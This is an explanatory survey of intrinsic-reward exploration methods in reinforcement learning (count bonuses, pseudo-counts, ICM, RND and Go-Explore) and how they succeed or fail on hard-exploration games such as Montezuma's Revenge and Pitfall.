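# Hard-exploration games as tests of intrinsic rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, NetHack, MiniHack, Crafter and Minecraft

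## How intrinsic rewards work and how they fail

An intrinsic reward is one that a learning program computes for itself, usually for reaching something new or encountering something it predicted badly. Researchers add intrinsic rewards so that the program keeps exploring when its task gives almost no reward. They often test the idea on hard-exploration games, where points are so rare or so misleading that random play almost never finds them. The best-known test games are Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, both Atari games from the 1980s, along with NetHack, MiniHack, Crafter and Minecraft.

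### Learning when rewards are rare

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (slightly below 1) for every step of delay. In an Atari game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, and the reward is the change in score. Rewards from the game or task itself are called extrinsic.

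An agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. Every action looks equally good, so it keeps acting at random. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define rewards as sparse when uniformly random actions have almost no chance of reaching one. A reward may be far from the start, or it may be nearby but available for only a few steps. Deceptive rewards are worse because they encourage the wrong behavior. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, give the example of a rescue robot that is also told to limit damage to itself. Early on, exploring is far more likely to damage the robot than to find a survivor, so the robot learns to stay put.

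The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it currently rates highest, and with probability ε it takes a random one. This works remarkably well in games that give rewards often. But if reaching the first reward takes 20 exact moves, with four actions to choose from each time, random play finds the sequence about once in a trillion tries. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, note that the number of steps rules like this need grows exponentially with the size of the state space.

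### The combined reward and three bonuses

Intrinsic rewards fill the gap by changing what the agent trains on:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, or bonus, and β is a positive weight on the bonus. The agent trains on r, while researchers normally judge it on r_ext alone. The agent can also train on only the bonus, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) did across Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and other simulated worlds.

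One way to compute r_int is to count the visits to each state s, written N(s), and give a bonus of 1/√N(s), which starts at 1 and shrinks with each later visit. The square root has a statistical basis, since uncertainty about what a state leads to shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks how much the agent may still have to learn there. This method works in a small grid and is supported by proofs. On an Atari screen, a moving enemy or a new digit in the score is enough to make a different state, so few states recur.

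Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they read off a density model. A density model gives each state a probability ρ, based on all the states so far, and can give a state it has never met a fair probability if similar ones were common. Suppose the model now observes the state once more and updates, and the probability rises to ρ′. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ visits to this state out of n̂ visits in total, the two values would be

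ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

These are two equations in two unknowns. Putting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and so

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A state whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.010989 has a pseudo-count of 10. If the update had raised it to 0.02, the pseudo-count would be about 1, because a large jump means that the model had been trained on few similar states. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of β / √(N̂ + 0.01) to the reward, with β = 0.05. The small constant keeps the bonus finite, so a new state gets 0.5 and one with a pseudo-count of 100 gets about 0.005. In a trial on the Atari game Freeway, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true visit counts, but on average they grew linearly with them.

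The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) pays for prediction error instead. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, started from the trouble with predicting raw pixels: an agent that watches leaves in a breeze will never predict them well, and would collect a bonus for watching them indefinitely. ICM therefore predicts in a learned feature space φ. One network, the inverse model, looks at the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes φ, and because the leaves say nothing about the action, φ has no reason to encode them. A second network, the forward model, takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The bonus is its error, with a scaling factor η:

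r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

ICM thus measures how badly the agent predicts the result of its own action, in features that ought to track what it can control.

Random Network Distillation (RND), from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does not predict the future at all. It uses a target network f with random weights that never change, and a predictor network f̂ that learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent visits. For a state s the agent has just reached,

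r_int = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary, but a neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error measures how unfamiliar s is. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of data is a reason to explore. RND eliminates randomness and lack of capacity as causes, because the target is a fixed function that the predictor could in principle copy exactly.

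### Noise that pays

The noisy-TV problem occurs when an agent is drawn to a source of randomness that stays unpredictable and gives it nothing to learn. The name comes from a thought experiment about a television showing white noise, where every frame is new and no model can predict the next one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) attributes the problem to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data reduces. A bonus that treats both as novelty will be largest where the noise is strongest.

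A plain count bonus gives the agent 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has seen the current observation, including this time. Entering a room for the hundredth time therefore yields 1/√100 = 0.1. If a nearby screen shows one of a million images at random, nearly all of them are still unseen after a hundred looks, so the next look yields about 1, ten times as much as the room. After 100,000 looks, nine out of ten still yield 1. Over the first hundred visits, the room yields about 18.6 in total and the screen almost exactly 100, though the agent has learned nothing from the screen that helps it anywhere else. For the bonus per look to fall to 0.1, the agent would have to see each image about a hundred times. That takes a hundred million looks, about a fifth of the roughly 490 million decisions in most of Burda and colleagues' Atari runs. If the screen showed true white noise, the images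 would never repeat and the bonus would never fall.

A pseudo-count can reduce this problem if its density model treats all the images as alike. ICM filters out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but if the agent holds a remote control, the button it pressed can be inferred from the picture, so the noise enters ICM's features. RND doesn't have to predict a random outcome, but a random picture is still an unfamiliar input. Catacora Ocana and colleagues cite two experiments in which white noise over the frames of Montezuma's Revenge cut RND's score to nearly zero.

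A better optimiser may not get an agent past the screen. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, using an example in which an agent chooses once, at startup, between two modes. Inspection tells it whether an alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display dark. Play keeps the display lit with random symbols that follow a rule the agent already knows, but never tells it whether the alarm will ring. With only four symbols, every optimal policy for a pseudo-count bonus summed over any horizon of 64 steps or more skips the inspection. The same is true of a reward for surprising observations at every discount factor below 1. The example is artificial and doesn't show what an agent would do while still learning, but the failure in it comes from the reward, not from slow learning.

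One old proposal is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error, rather than the error itself. White noise then produces no reward on average. Progress is hard to measure, though. In a test world with noisy cells, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that rewarding one-step improvement left the agent's model with a mean error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. This happened because single noisy samples produced spurious progress. Hou and colleagues, who propose a steadier estimate, still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

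### Bonuses that run out, and frontiers that get lost

Noise keeps a bonus too high, but a bonus can also vanish too early, before the agent has finished exploring or learned to use what it found. Some fading is intended, since the extrinsic reward should eventually take over. But a count bonus for a room with a key in it falls to 0.1 after a hundred visits and 0.01 after ten thousand, whether or not the agent has discovered what the key opens. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that once the bonus has vanished, nothing draws the agent back to the room, even if it could still learn something there, and exploration falls back on random actions. How fast a bonus fades varies by method. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) reports that bonuses based on model error, including RND and ICM-style curiosity, decayed quickly in its training runs as the models learned their easy environments,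 while plain counts faded less.

Detachment occurs when an agent loses track of areas where plenty of bonus remains. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze, where it finds new bonus and explores the whole maze. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers as much bonus as before, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path to it, and its neural network has probably forgotten the way. With no bonus left near the start in either direction, exploration stalls.

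In derailment, the agent's training favours going back to a promising state, but its exploratory noise keeps knocking it off the route. An agent that deviates at random on 5% of its steps completes a precise 20-step route about 36% of the time, and a precise 200-step route about once in 28,000 attempts. Most routes allow some errors, so the real odds are better, but they fall with length in the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed detachment and derailment as hypotheses about why bonus methods stalled on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. They built Go-Explore to avoid both problems by storing promising states and returning to them before exploring further. Its high scores fit the hypotheses but don't test either one separately, since Go-Explore differs from the bonus methods in several ways.

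### Bonuses that pull against the task

A bonus can also be large enough to draw the agent away from the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small map that has extrinsic rewards near the top and a long unexplored corridor along the bottom. Suppose the rewards at the top total 1, and each of the corridor's 50 squares gives a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited that square. With β at 0.1, the corridor is worth 5 on the first trip and remains worth more than the task until the agent has walked it about 25 times. With β at 0.01, it is worth only 0.5 on the first trip, less than the task. Nobody knows the right β for a new game in advance, and the best value can change during training. Chen and colleagues found that RND's bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the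 Atari game James Bond an agent without any bonus scored much better.

In this example the distraction wears off because the count bonus shrinks. A bonus that persists permanently changes the problem the agent is solving and, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns, can bias the final policy away from the best one for the task. Keeping the bonus from vanishing therefore fixes one failure but makes the distraction permanent. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues dealt with this by training one network on a range of β values, including β = 0, and using the β = 0 policy when only the score matters.

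### New to the agent, or new in this episode

Intrinsic rewards can measure two kinds of novelty. Lifetime novelty, which papers such as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also call global, compares a state with everything the agent has met in training. Episodic novelty compares the state only with what has happened in the current episode, so it resets each episode. Pseudo-counts, ICM and RND in their standard forms all measure lifetime novelty.

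Lifetime and episodic bonuses can each fail on tasks that call for the other. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, consider a game that draws a new map for every episode. If the agent counts visits to map positions over its lifetime, visits to the top-left corner of old maps reduce the bonus for the top-left corner of a new map, although the goal may be there. An episodic count avoids this problem because it restarts with each map. But an episodic bonus fails on a single fixed map with M corridors, where one corridor ends in a reward and each episode lasts just long enough to walk one of them. Every corridor is equally new at the start of every episode, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to try a different one, and it settles on the right corridor with probability 1/M. A lifetime bonus would shrink for corridors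 the agent had already tried, which would lead it to try others.

Many later methods combine episodic and lifetime novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues multiply an episodic bonus by a lifetime factor, which they derive from RND and keep between 1 and 5. Their bonus does not vanish because the episodic part remains when the lifetime factor falls to 1. Other methods, such as the elliptical episodic bonus, use only episodic novelty.

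### What a game must contain to show a failure

A game can reveal the noisy-TV problem only if it contains randomness. In a deterministic game, a good enough forward model can reduce its prediction error to zero everywhere, so an agent that would sit in front of a noisy screen forever shows no sign of the problem. Atari researchers often add randomness through sticky actions, which repeat the previous action with some probability, usually 0.25. In Burda and colleagues' tests on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, an agent with a bonus for forward-prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary no model could predict whether the next step would cross it. Catacora Ocana and colleagues ran ICM in a seven-room maze, where it reached the goal in nearly every episode without sticky actions but never in 40,000 episodes with them.

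Detachment requires branching routes, each with more novelty than the agent can use up in one go. A single corridor has only one frontier, at the far end, so the agent has no other frontier to forget. Derailment requires long routes on which a mistake has serious consequences, such as killing the character. If a wrong step wastes only a second, exploratory noise looks harmless.

Confusing lifetime novelty with episodic novelty causes no visible problem when every episode uses the same map, because a lifetime bonus works there. New maps are needed to distinguish a method that explores well in general from one that has gradually used up the novelty of a single map.

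An exploration bonus that shrinks with repeated visits can become too small to outweigh penalties. If no reward is negative, even a tiny bonus is enough to favour exploring. But if exploring loses the agent 0.05 points per step on average and the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, the bonus exceeds the penalty only until the 400th visit. After that, standing still is the better policy. Death acts as a hidden penalty because the agent loses any bonus it could have collected later, so it may learn to stop just short of the obstacle it needs to cross.

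Distraction is hard to see in a game where reaching new rooms also leads to points, and a β that is too large does little harm there. A game with many kinds of progress separates novelty from usefulness. Tracking each achievement separately can also reveal a form of forgetting that a single score may not show. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an agent that learns to swim until swimming no longer earns a bonus, then learns to climb, and by then can no longer swim.

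The six games contain these features in very different proportions. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game with a fixed map, 24 rooms in its first level, and keys, doors and many ways to die. Pitfall, also on Atari, spreads 32 treasures over 255 jungle screens and deducts points for common mistakes. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game that generates more than 50 new levels for each playthrough and has hundreds of kinds of objects and creatures. MiniHack uses NetHack's engine to create small tasks, so that researchers can test one difficulty at a time. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that generates a new world for each episode and records which of 22 achievements the agent unlocks, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. Minecraft is a practically unlimited three-dimensional world of blocks in which players gather materials and craft tools, with no built-in score.

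## Montezuma's Revenge: the game that shaped the bonus methods

Montezuma's Revenge became the main test of intrinsic rewards because methods that mastered most Atari games scored nothing on it. The pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues in 2016 and the RND agent of Burda and colleagues in 2018 did the most to raise scores. Both groups made many of their design decisions using this game, so their methods partly reflect its peculiarities.

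### The first level

The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through the chambers of a pyramid. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) maps the 24 rooms of the first level, where Joe starts near the top and finishes in a room at the bottom left. Skulls, laser gates, disappearing bridges and long falls can kill him, but the score never goes down. He can pick up keys, gems, a sword for killing enemies and a torch for seeing in dark rooms.

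The level has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once. The final room is behind two locked doors, so Joe must reach them with two keys, and a player who uses every key on the nearest door cannot finish. According to Lintunen and Machado, finishing requires at least three keys and visiting at least 15 rooms.

Even the first key takes a long sequence of moves. Sasikumar's *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists them: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy skull and climb one more ladder to the key. The agent earns no points until it touches the key, and a bad jump on the way kills it. It must then return almost to the start, where the key will open one of two doors (*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*,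 2016). The agent chooses among 18 joystick actions once every four frames, and Lintunen and Machado put the route to the key at about 70 such decisions.

### Why DQN scored 0

DQN (Deep Q-Network) is the DeepMind program that reached human level on most Atari games in 2015. It estimates the return from each action and chooses actions by an epsilon-greedy rule. Sasikumar notes that DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a later method that runs several copies of the agent in parallel, also scored 0 after 200 million frames, and that the trained agent tended to die almost immediately.

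Random moves can reach the key because many different sequences work. Burda and colleagues report that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. In 50 million decisions, it would pick up the key a hundred times or more.

DQN probably does worse than random play because it stops acting at random early in training. After that it mostly repeats whatever action its network rates highest, and those ratings are meaningless until it finds a reward. It can spend thousands of episodes walking off the same platform. It also learns slowly from the rare success. DQN updates its estimate for each decision using its estimate for the next one, so the value of the key must propagate back through about 70 decisions. Discounting matters less, because with γ at 0.99 a reward 70 decisions away keeps about half its value.

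Agents that learn better from rare rewards get further without any bonus. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, averaged 2,497 points in Burda and colleagues' tests, and they cite three other methods that reliably reach about 2,500. Better learning also helps agents that play one game at a time. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, averages 4,187 points, while Rainbow, an improved DQN, averages 40. Wayfarer learns skills such as going right and down a ladder, so it can reach the key in a handful of choices instead of 70. These skills help it explore as well as learn, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Still, DQN's score of 0 doesn't reflect only how hard the game is to explore, and when a bonus method scores 2,500 after a long training run, the bonus may have contributed nothing.

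### Pseudo-counts reach 15 rooms

Bellemare and colleagues derived their pseudo-counts from a simple density model. They shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. For each pixel, a separate predictor estimated the probability of its shade from up to four neighbouring pixels, using an algorithm called context tree switching. Multiplying the 1,764 estimates gave the probability of the whole screen. A new room changes much of the picture, while a skull that has moved a little changes only a few pixels, so the new room starts with a very low probability and a high bonus.

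They added the bonus to Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating returns, and ran five trials. They tracked where the agents went by reading the room number from the game's memory, which the agents could not see. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The bonus agent averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600. According to Sasikumar, no earlier agent had visited more than three rooms without help tailored to the game.

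This result also depended on a change to DQN's training target. Bellemare and colleagues mixed in the return the agent went on to collect, so that a distant reward could change the value estimates for early decisions in a single update. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent without one, but its value estimates soon became unreliable and its performance collapsed.

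They tested the bonus on five games that epsilon-greedy explores poorly. It brought quick progress on several, most of all Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, a game of mazes and monster-filled rooms. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, starting with optimistic value estimates also helped. They also added pseudo-counts to A3C on 60 games. The number of games on which the agent failed to beat random play by at least 50% fell from 15 to 10.

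The A3C runs also showed that scores depend heavily on whether losing a life ends the training episode. Many researchers had been ending it there. With that rule, A3C with the bonus averaged 142 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, compared with 1,127 when the episode continued until the game was over. The stricter rule probably makes the agent too cautious, because it loses all future bonus whenever it loses a life.

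Sasikumar got similar results with a different system. The agent used a linear model instead of a deep network, with a fixed set of visual features such as the relative positions of coloured blocks. It counted those features rather than whole screens. It visited 14 rooms and reached the same peak score of 6,600. So the particular density model was probably not essential, as long as the counts carried over from one screen to similar ones.

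### RND and its design choices

RND raised the average to 8,152 points, above the 4,753 usually reported for human players. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues trained on 1.97 billion frames, equivalent to more than a year of continuous play, using 128 copies of the game in parallel. That is about 20 times the pseudo-count agent's 100 million frames, so the fairest comparison is with Burda and colleagues' own PPO agent, which scored 2,497 points. RND built on PPO but also changed how the agent adds up its rewards, and they tested most of the changes one by one.

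The most distinctive change was to let the intrinsic return continue across episodes, so that the agent counted bonuses it would collect in later games. This removed the hidden penalty that death carries when the return stops at game over. Burda and colleagues compare the agent with a person trying to reach a secret room, who loses only the time it takes to play back to the same spot if she fails. They could not do the same for points, because the agent might then learn to take an easy reward near the start, die and repeat this forever.

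They tested this first on agents that received no extrinsic reward. Agents whose return continued past game over found more rooms than those whose return stopped there, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points. When Burda and colleagues restored the extrinsic reward, the continuing return still led to more rooms, but the average score was about the same. They think the extrinsic reward was already enough to preserve useful behavior.

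Combining a return that continues with one that stops requires two value estimates. PPO relies on a value function, a network's prediction of the return from each state. Because the total return is a sum, RND can predict its two parts separately and add them:

V = V_E + V_I

Here V_E is the predicted extrinsic return and V_I the predicted intrinsic return. The benefit of two estimates is that the agent can apply different rules to points and to the bonus. When both returns stopped at game over, a single estimate worked slightly better, although Burda and colleagues had expected the separation itself to help by giving the network more to learn from.

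The discount factor is one such rule. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value, while at 0.999 it counts for 74%. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Raising the intrinsic discount factor as well lowered the score, even though the agent had found more rooms with the higher value in runs without extrinsic reward. A distant bonus may have faded by the time the agent can reach it reliably, which could explain the lower score, but the experiments don't establish this.

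RND's target network has frozen weights, so it cannot adapt to the scale of the images it receives. If those images vary too little in brightness, its outputs will be nearly identical, and the predictor's error will barely distinguish new screens from familiar ones. Burda and colleagues therefore normalized each pixel by subtracting its running average, dividing by its running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, so that its weight relative to the game's points would stay roughly constant between games and over time. They call normalizing the images crucial, but they published no run without it, so how much it contributed to the result is unknown.

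RND also scored higher with more parallel games. Its bonus for a new place fades as the predictor trains on that place, and the policy has to learn the way there before that happens. Burda and colleagues increased the number of games while keeping the predictor's training batches the same size, so the bonus faded at the same rate but the policy had more experience to learn from in each update. With 1,024 games and a recurrent network, which can remember earlier screens, the average score reached 10,070. The best single result came from a longer run with only 32 games, in which one agent visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500. Larger batches often make training more stable in any case, so the gain from more games may not come entirely from the policy learning before the bonus fades.

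They also varied the prediction task while keeping everything else fixed. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's features scored 400, about what the first key and one door are worth, because sticky actions kept it at the boundary between two rooms. Another agent, with a bonus for errors in compressing and reconstructing the current screen, scored less than RND but more than plain PPO. A random target network was therefore the best of the three measures of unfamiliar screens here, but not the only useful one.

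Small differences between these runs mean little. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten random seeds instead of five, they got a very different average. They attributed the difference mainly to early all-or-nothing choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

These results have since been surpassed. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports an average of 196,312 points using state resets during training, compared with about 14,500 for the best agent in its table that trains on intrinsic rewards.

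### Living dangerously

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall behaved similarly.

They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations remain rare in the agent's experience because such situations are hard to get into. An agent can stand on a ladder indefinitely, but a jump over a skull lasts only a fraction of a second, and a badly timed one ends the attempt. The predictor therefore trains on many frames of ladders and few of narrow escapes, so the bonus for escapes stays higher.

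The bonus over a single episode fits this account. Burda and colleagues plotted it for the first episode in which an agent picked up the torch. It spiked when the agent found an object or passed a difficult obstacle, but also when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Only some of these events lead to new parts of the level, but the bonus does not distinguish between them. A state may be rare because the agent has only just discovered it or because the agent cannot stay in it for long, and returning to the second kind of state does not open up anything new.

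The skull patrols a regular path and RND does not predict its movement, so this is not the noisy-TV problem. The attraction should weaken as the predictor is trained on more jumps. But an agent that has run out of reliable points and new rooms may have no better source of reward, and it loses little by dying because its intrinsic return continues after game over. These experiments did not test whether the behavior disappears when the intrinsic return stops at game over.

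### Failures the game exposes

The vanishing bonus is easy to see in Montezuma's Revenge because a discovery often leads to reward only much later. In Burda and colleagues' runs without extrinsic reward, agents got their best scores while interacting with keys and other objects. Once those interactions became repetitive, the bonus faded and the agents had no reason to continue. Bellemare and colleagues found that their density model learned much faster than DQN, so a screen could stop looking new before the agent had learned how to use it. Across their 60 games, a bonus of 1/N also did worse than one of 1/√N, and they suspected that the 1/N bonus shrank too abruptly. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that repeatedly retraining a policy on a constantly changing bonus is inherently inefficient.

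Detachment is harder to prove. The level has the branching routes that detachment requires, starting in the first room. Runs that went left also differed greatly from runs that went right, which is consistent with agents rarely going back. Total room counts cannot confirm this, because they add up rooms visited in different episodes. The bonus does sometimes bring an agent back. Sasikumar's agent found a reward at a dead end and kept returning there for several episodes, until the novelty bonus in the opposite direction drew it away.

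More time near the frontier would not solve RND's problem with keys. To finish the level, the agent must walk past doors it could open and save two keys for the end. Opening a door earns immediate points and usually reveals something new, so both the game score and the novelty bonus favour using the key. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent only occasionally stumbled on the right strategy. They concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long stretch of play.

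### Failures it hides

The game's map never changes, which suits bonuses for lifetime novelty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes modified versions that shuffle items among the rooms or move the starting position within the room. Both are fixed in the original game, so a high score does not show that an agent could explore a pyramid it had never seen.

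The rooms also differ so clearly in layout and contents that Bellemare and colleagues' density model could work with tiny grey images and no memory of how the agent got there. Judging novelty from a single screen is much easier here than in a game where distant places look almost the same.

Reaching a new room also usually means progress. Agents trained only on RND's bonus still scored thousands of points, because they needed keys to get through doors and the game awards points for both. Apart from the problem of saving keys, it is therefore rarely apparent in this game when the bonus distracts an agent. The game also has little randomness of its own. Hou and colleagues tested their learning-progress bonus against noise on other Atari games, and used Montezuma's Revenge only to check that it could handle sparse rewards. Their method made progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed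 50 million.

Finally, dying carries little penalty and can even help. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) explains that Joe returns to the place where he entered the room and keeps his keys. In the first room, the agent can therefore take the key, die on purpose and reappear near the doors, skipping the journey back. The skull also vanishes after one collision, as *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) points out, so an agent with a spare life can sacrifice it to make the route safer. When the *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* experiments allowed only one life, which ruled out these shortcuts, neither Double DQN nor an agent with an exploration bonus got out of the first room.

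## Pitfall: penalties, look-alike rooms and search from saved states

Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall deducts points for mistakes and has many rooms that look almost identical. As late as 2019, no bonus method had averaged more than zero points on it in a randomized test. The first high scores without human demonstrations came from programs that save game states, load the promising ones and search onward from there, rather than training an agent to seek novelty.

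### Why agents stand still

Pitfall's 255 jungle rooms form a loop, and crossing a screen underground moves the player three rooms along instead of one. The 32 treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each and 112,000 in total. The game stops after 20 minutes, or 18,000 decisions, which leaves less than five seconds per room if the player visits them all.

An agent loses points for mistakes such as touching a rolling barrel, sometimes only one point at a time. Until it finds a treasure, it can only lose points, and it can avoid every loss by doing nothing. Ecoffet and colleagues report that standard agents learn to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. Among the average scores they collected, DQN got −286, A3C −78 and RND −3, compared with 6,464 for an average human player. A3C with a pseudo-count bonus did worse than plain A3C, at −259, perhaps because it moved more and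 made more mistakes. RND's −3 is hard to interpret because an agent that never moved and one that crossed many rooms without finding a treasure could both score about zero.

Many Atari agents clip each reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. In Pitfall, clipping makes a one-point penalty count as much as a 5,000-point treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues say this makes learning nearly impossible, so they multiplied Pitfall's rewards by 0.001 instead.

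Distance also reduces the value of treasures to the agent. One set of good routes that Ecoffet and colleagues recorded took about 8,300 decisions to collect 35,824 points, or roughly one average treasure (3,500 points) every 800 decisions. With γ at 0.99, a treasure that far away is worth about one point now, no more than the smallest penalty. With γ at 0.999, it is worth nearly 1,600.

RND and pseudo-counts compute novelty from the screen, so an unvisited room that closely resembles earlier ones gives the agent only a small bonus. The agent may also need to act differently in two rooms that look the same, which it can do only if it remembers how it got there.

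### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, explores first and trains a policy afterwards. It keeps an archive of places it has reached. Storing every distinct screen would take too much memory, so it shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image and groups identical images into one cell. The 2019 version used 11-by-8-pixel images with about eight shades. For each cell, the archive holds a saved game state, the actions that led there, the score so far and the number of steps taken.

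At first the archive contains only the start of the game. Go-Explore then repeats a cycle of choosing a cell, returning to it, exploring from it and updating the archive. It chooses at random, but the odds favor cells it has rarely visited. In the improved version that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return then explore*, describe, a cell's weight in the draw is

W = 1 / √(C + 1)

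where C is the number of exploration runs that have passed through the cell. A cell with C = 3 has a weight of 0.5 and one with C = 99 has a weight of 0.1, so Go-Explore is five times as likely to choose the first.

To return, Go-Explore loads the saved state. It then explores by taking 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps going in one direction for a while. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route with the new one. This phase doesn't use a neural network.

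The archive prevents detachment because no cell's weight ever falls to zero, so Go-Explore can always return to an abandoned frontier. Loading a saved state also prevents derailment, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the route.

The search produces a list of actions rather than a policy, and the list works only if the game responds the same way every time. A single sticky action could ruin it. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, robustification, which trains a neural network in a randomized version of the game. This phase uses an existing method, the backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a recorded route and trains it with PPO until it matches the recorded score from there. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. In the 2019 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, training on one route succeeded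 in only 40% of attempts, but training on ten routes at once succeeded in all five. The network can outscore the routes it learns from because it is rewarded for points rather than for copying moves.

The most direct evidence of derailment comes from a simulated robot arm, not from Atari. The arm had to put an object on a shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a PPO agent with a count bonus based on the same cells that Go-Explore used. The agent never earned the task reward in two billion frames, while Go-Explore's search found successful routes for every shelf within 20 million. In all 20 bonus runs they analyzed, the agent gripped the object at least once, but it couldn't reliably get back to that state. In 18 of those runs, it gripped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though gripping was rarer and earned a larger bonus.

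### Adding domain knowledge

Without game-specific help, the 2019 version averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge but found no treasure in Pitfall. It stopped making progress after about 22 rooms, probably because it grouped different rooms into the same cell when their tiny images matched, and look-alike rooms can also be a problem for exploration bonuses. With 16 shades in the images instead of eight, it reached up to 30 rooms before running out of memory.

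The 2020 version adjusts the images automatically as the search goes on. It takes a sample of recent screens, tries different image sizes and numbers of shades, and keeps the settings that maximize

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the settings produce and T is the target number. H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, from 0 if all are in one cell to 1 if the spread is perfectly even. Producing twice the target number of cells divides the result by √2. With this change, Go-Explore's trained policies averaged 6,954 points on Pitfall, slightly more than an average human, and 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge.

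Domain knowledge raised both scores much further. In these runs, each cell combined the room number and the character's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys held. Short hand-written routines extracted this information from the screen. For example, one value of red appears only in the character, and a sudden jump from the right edge to the left means that the character has changed rooms. Room numbers distinguish rooms that look identical, and the search reached all 255 rooms of Pitfall using them.

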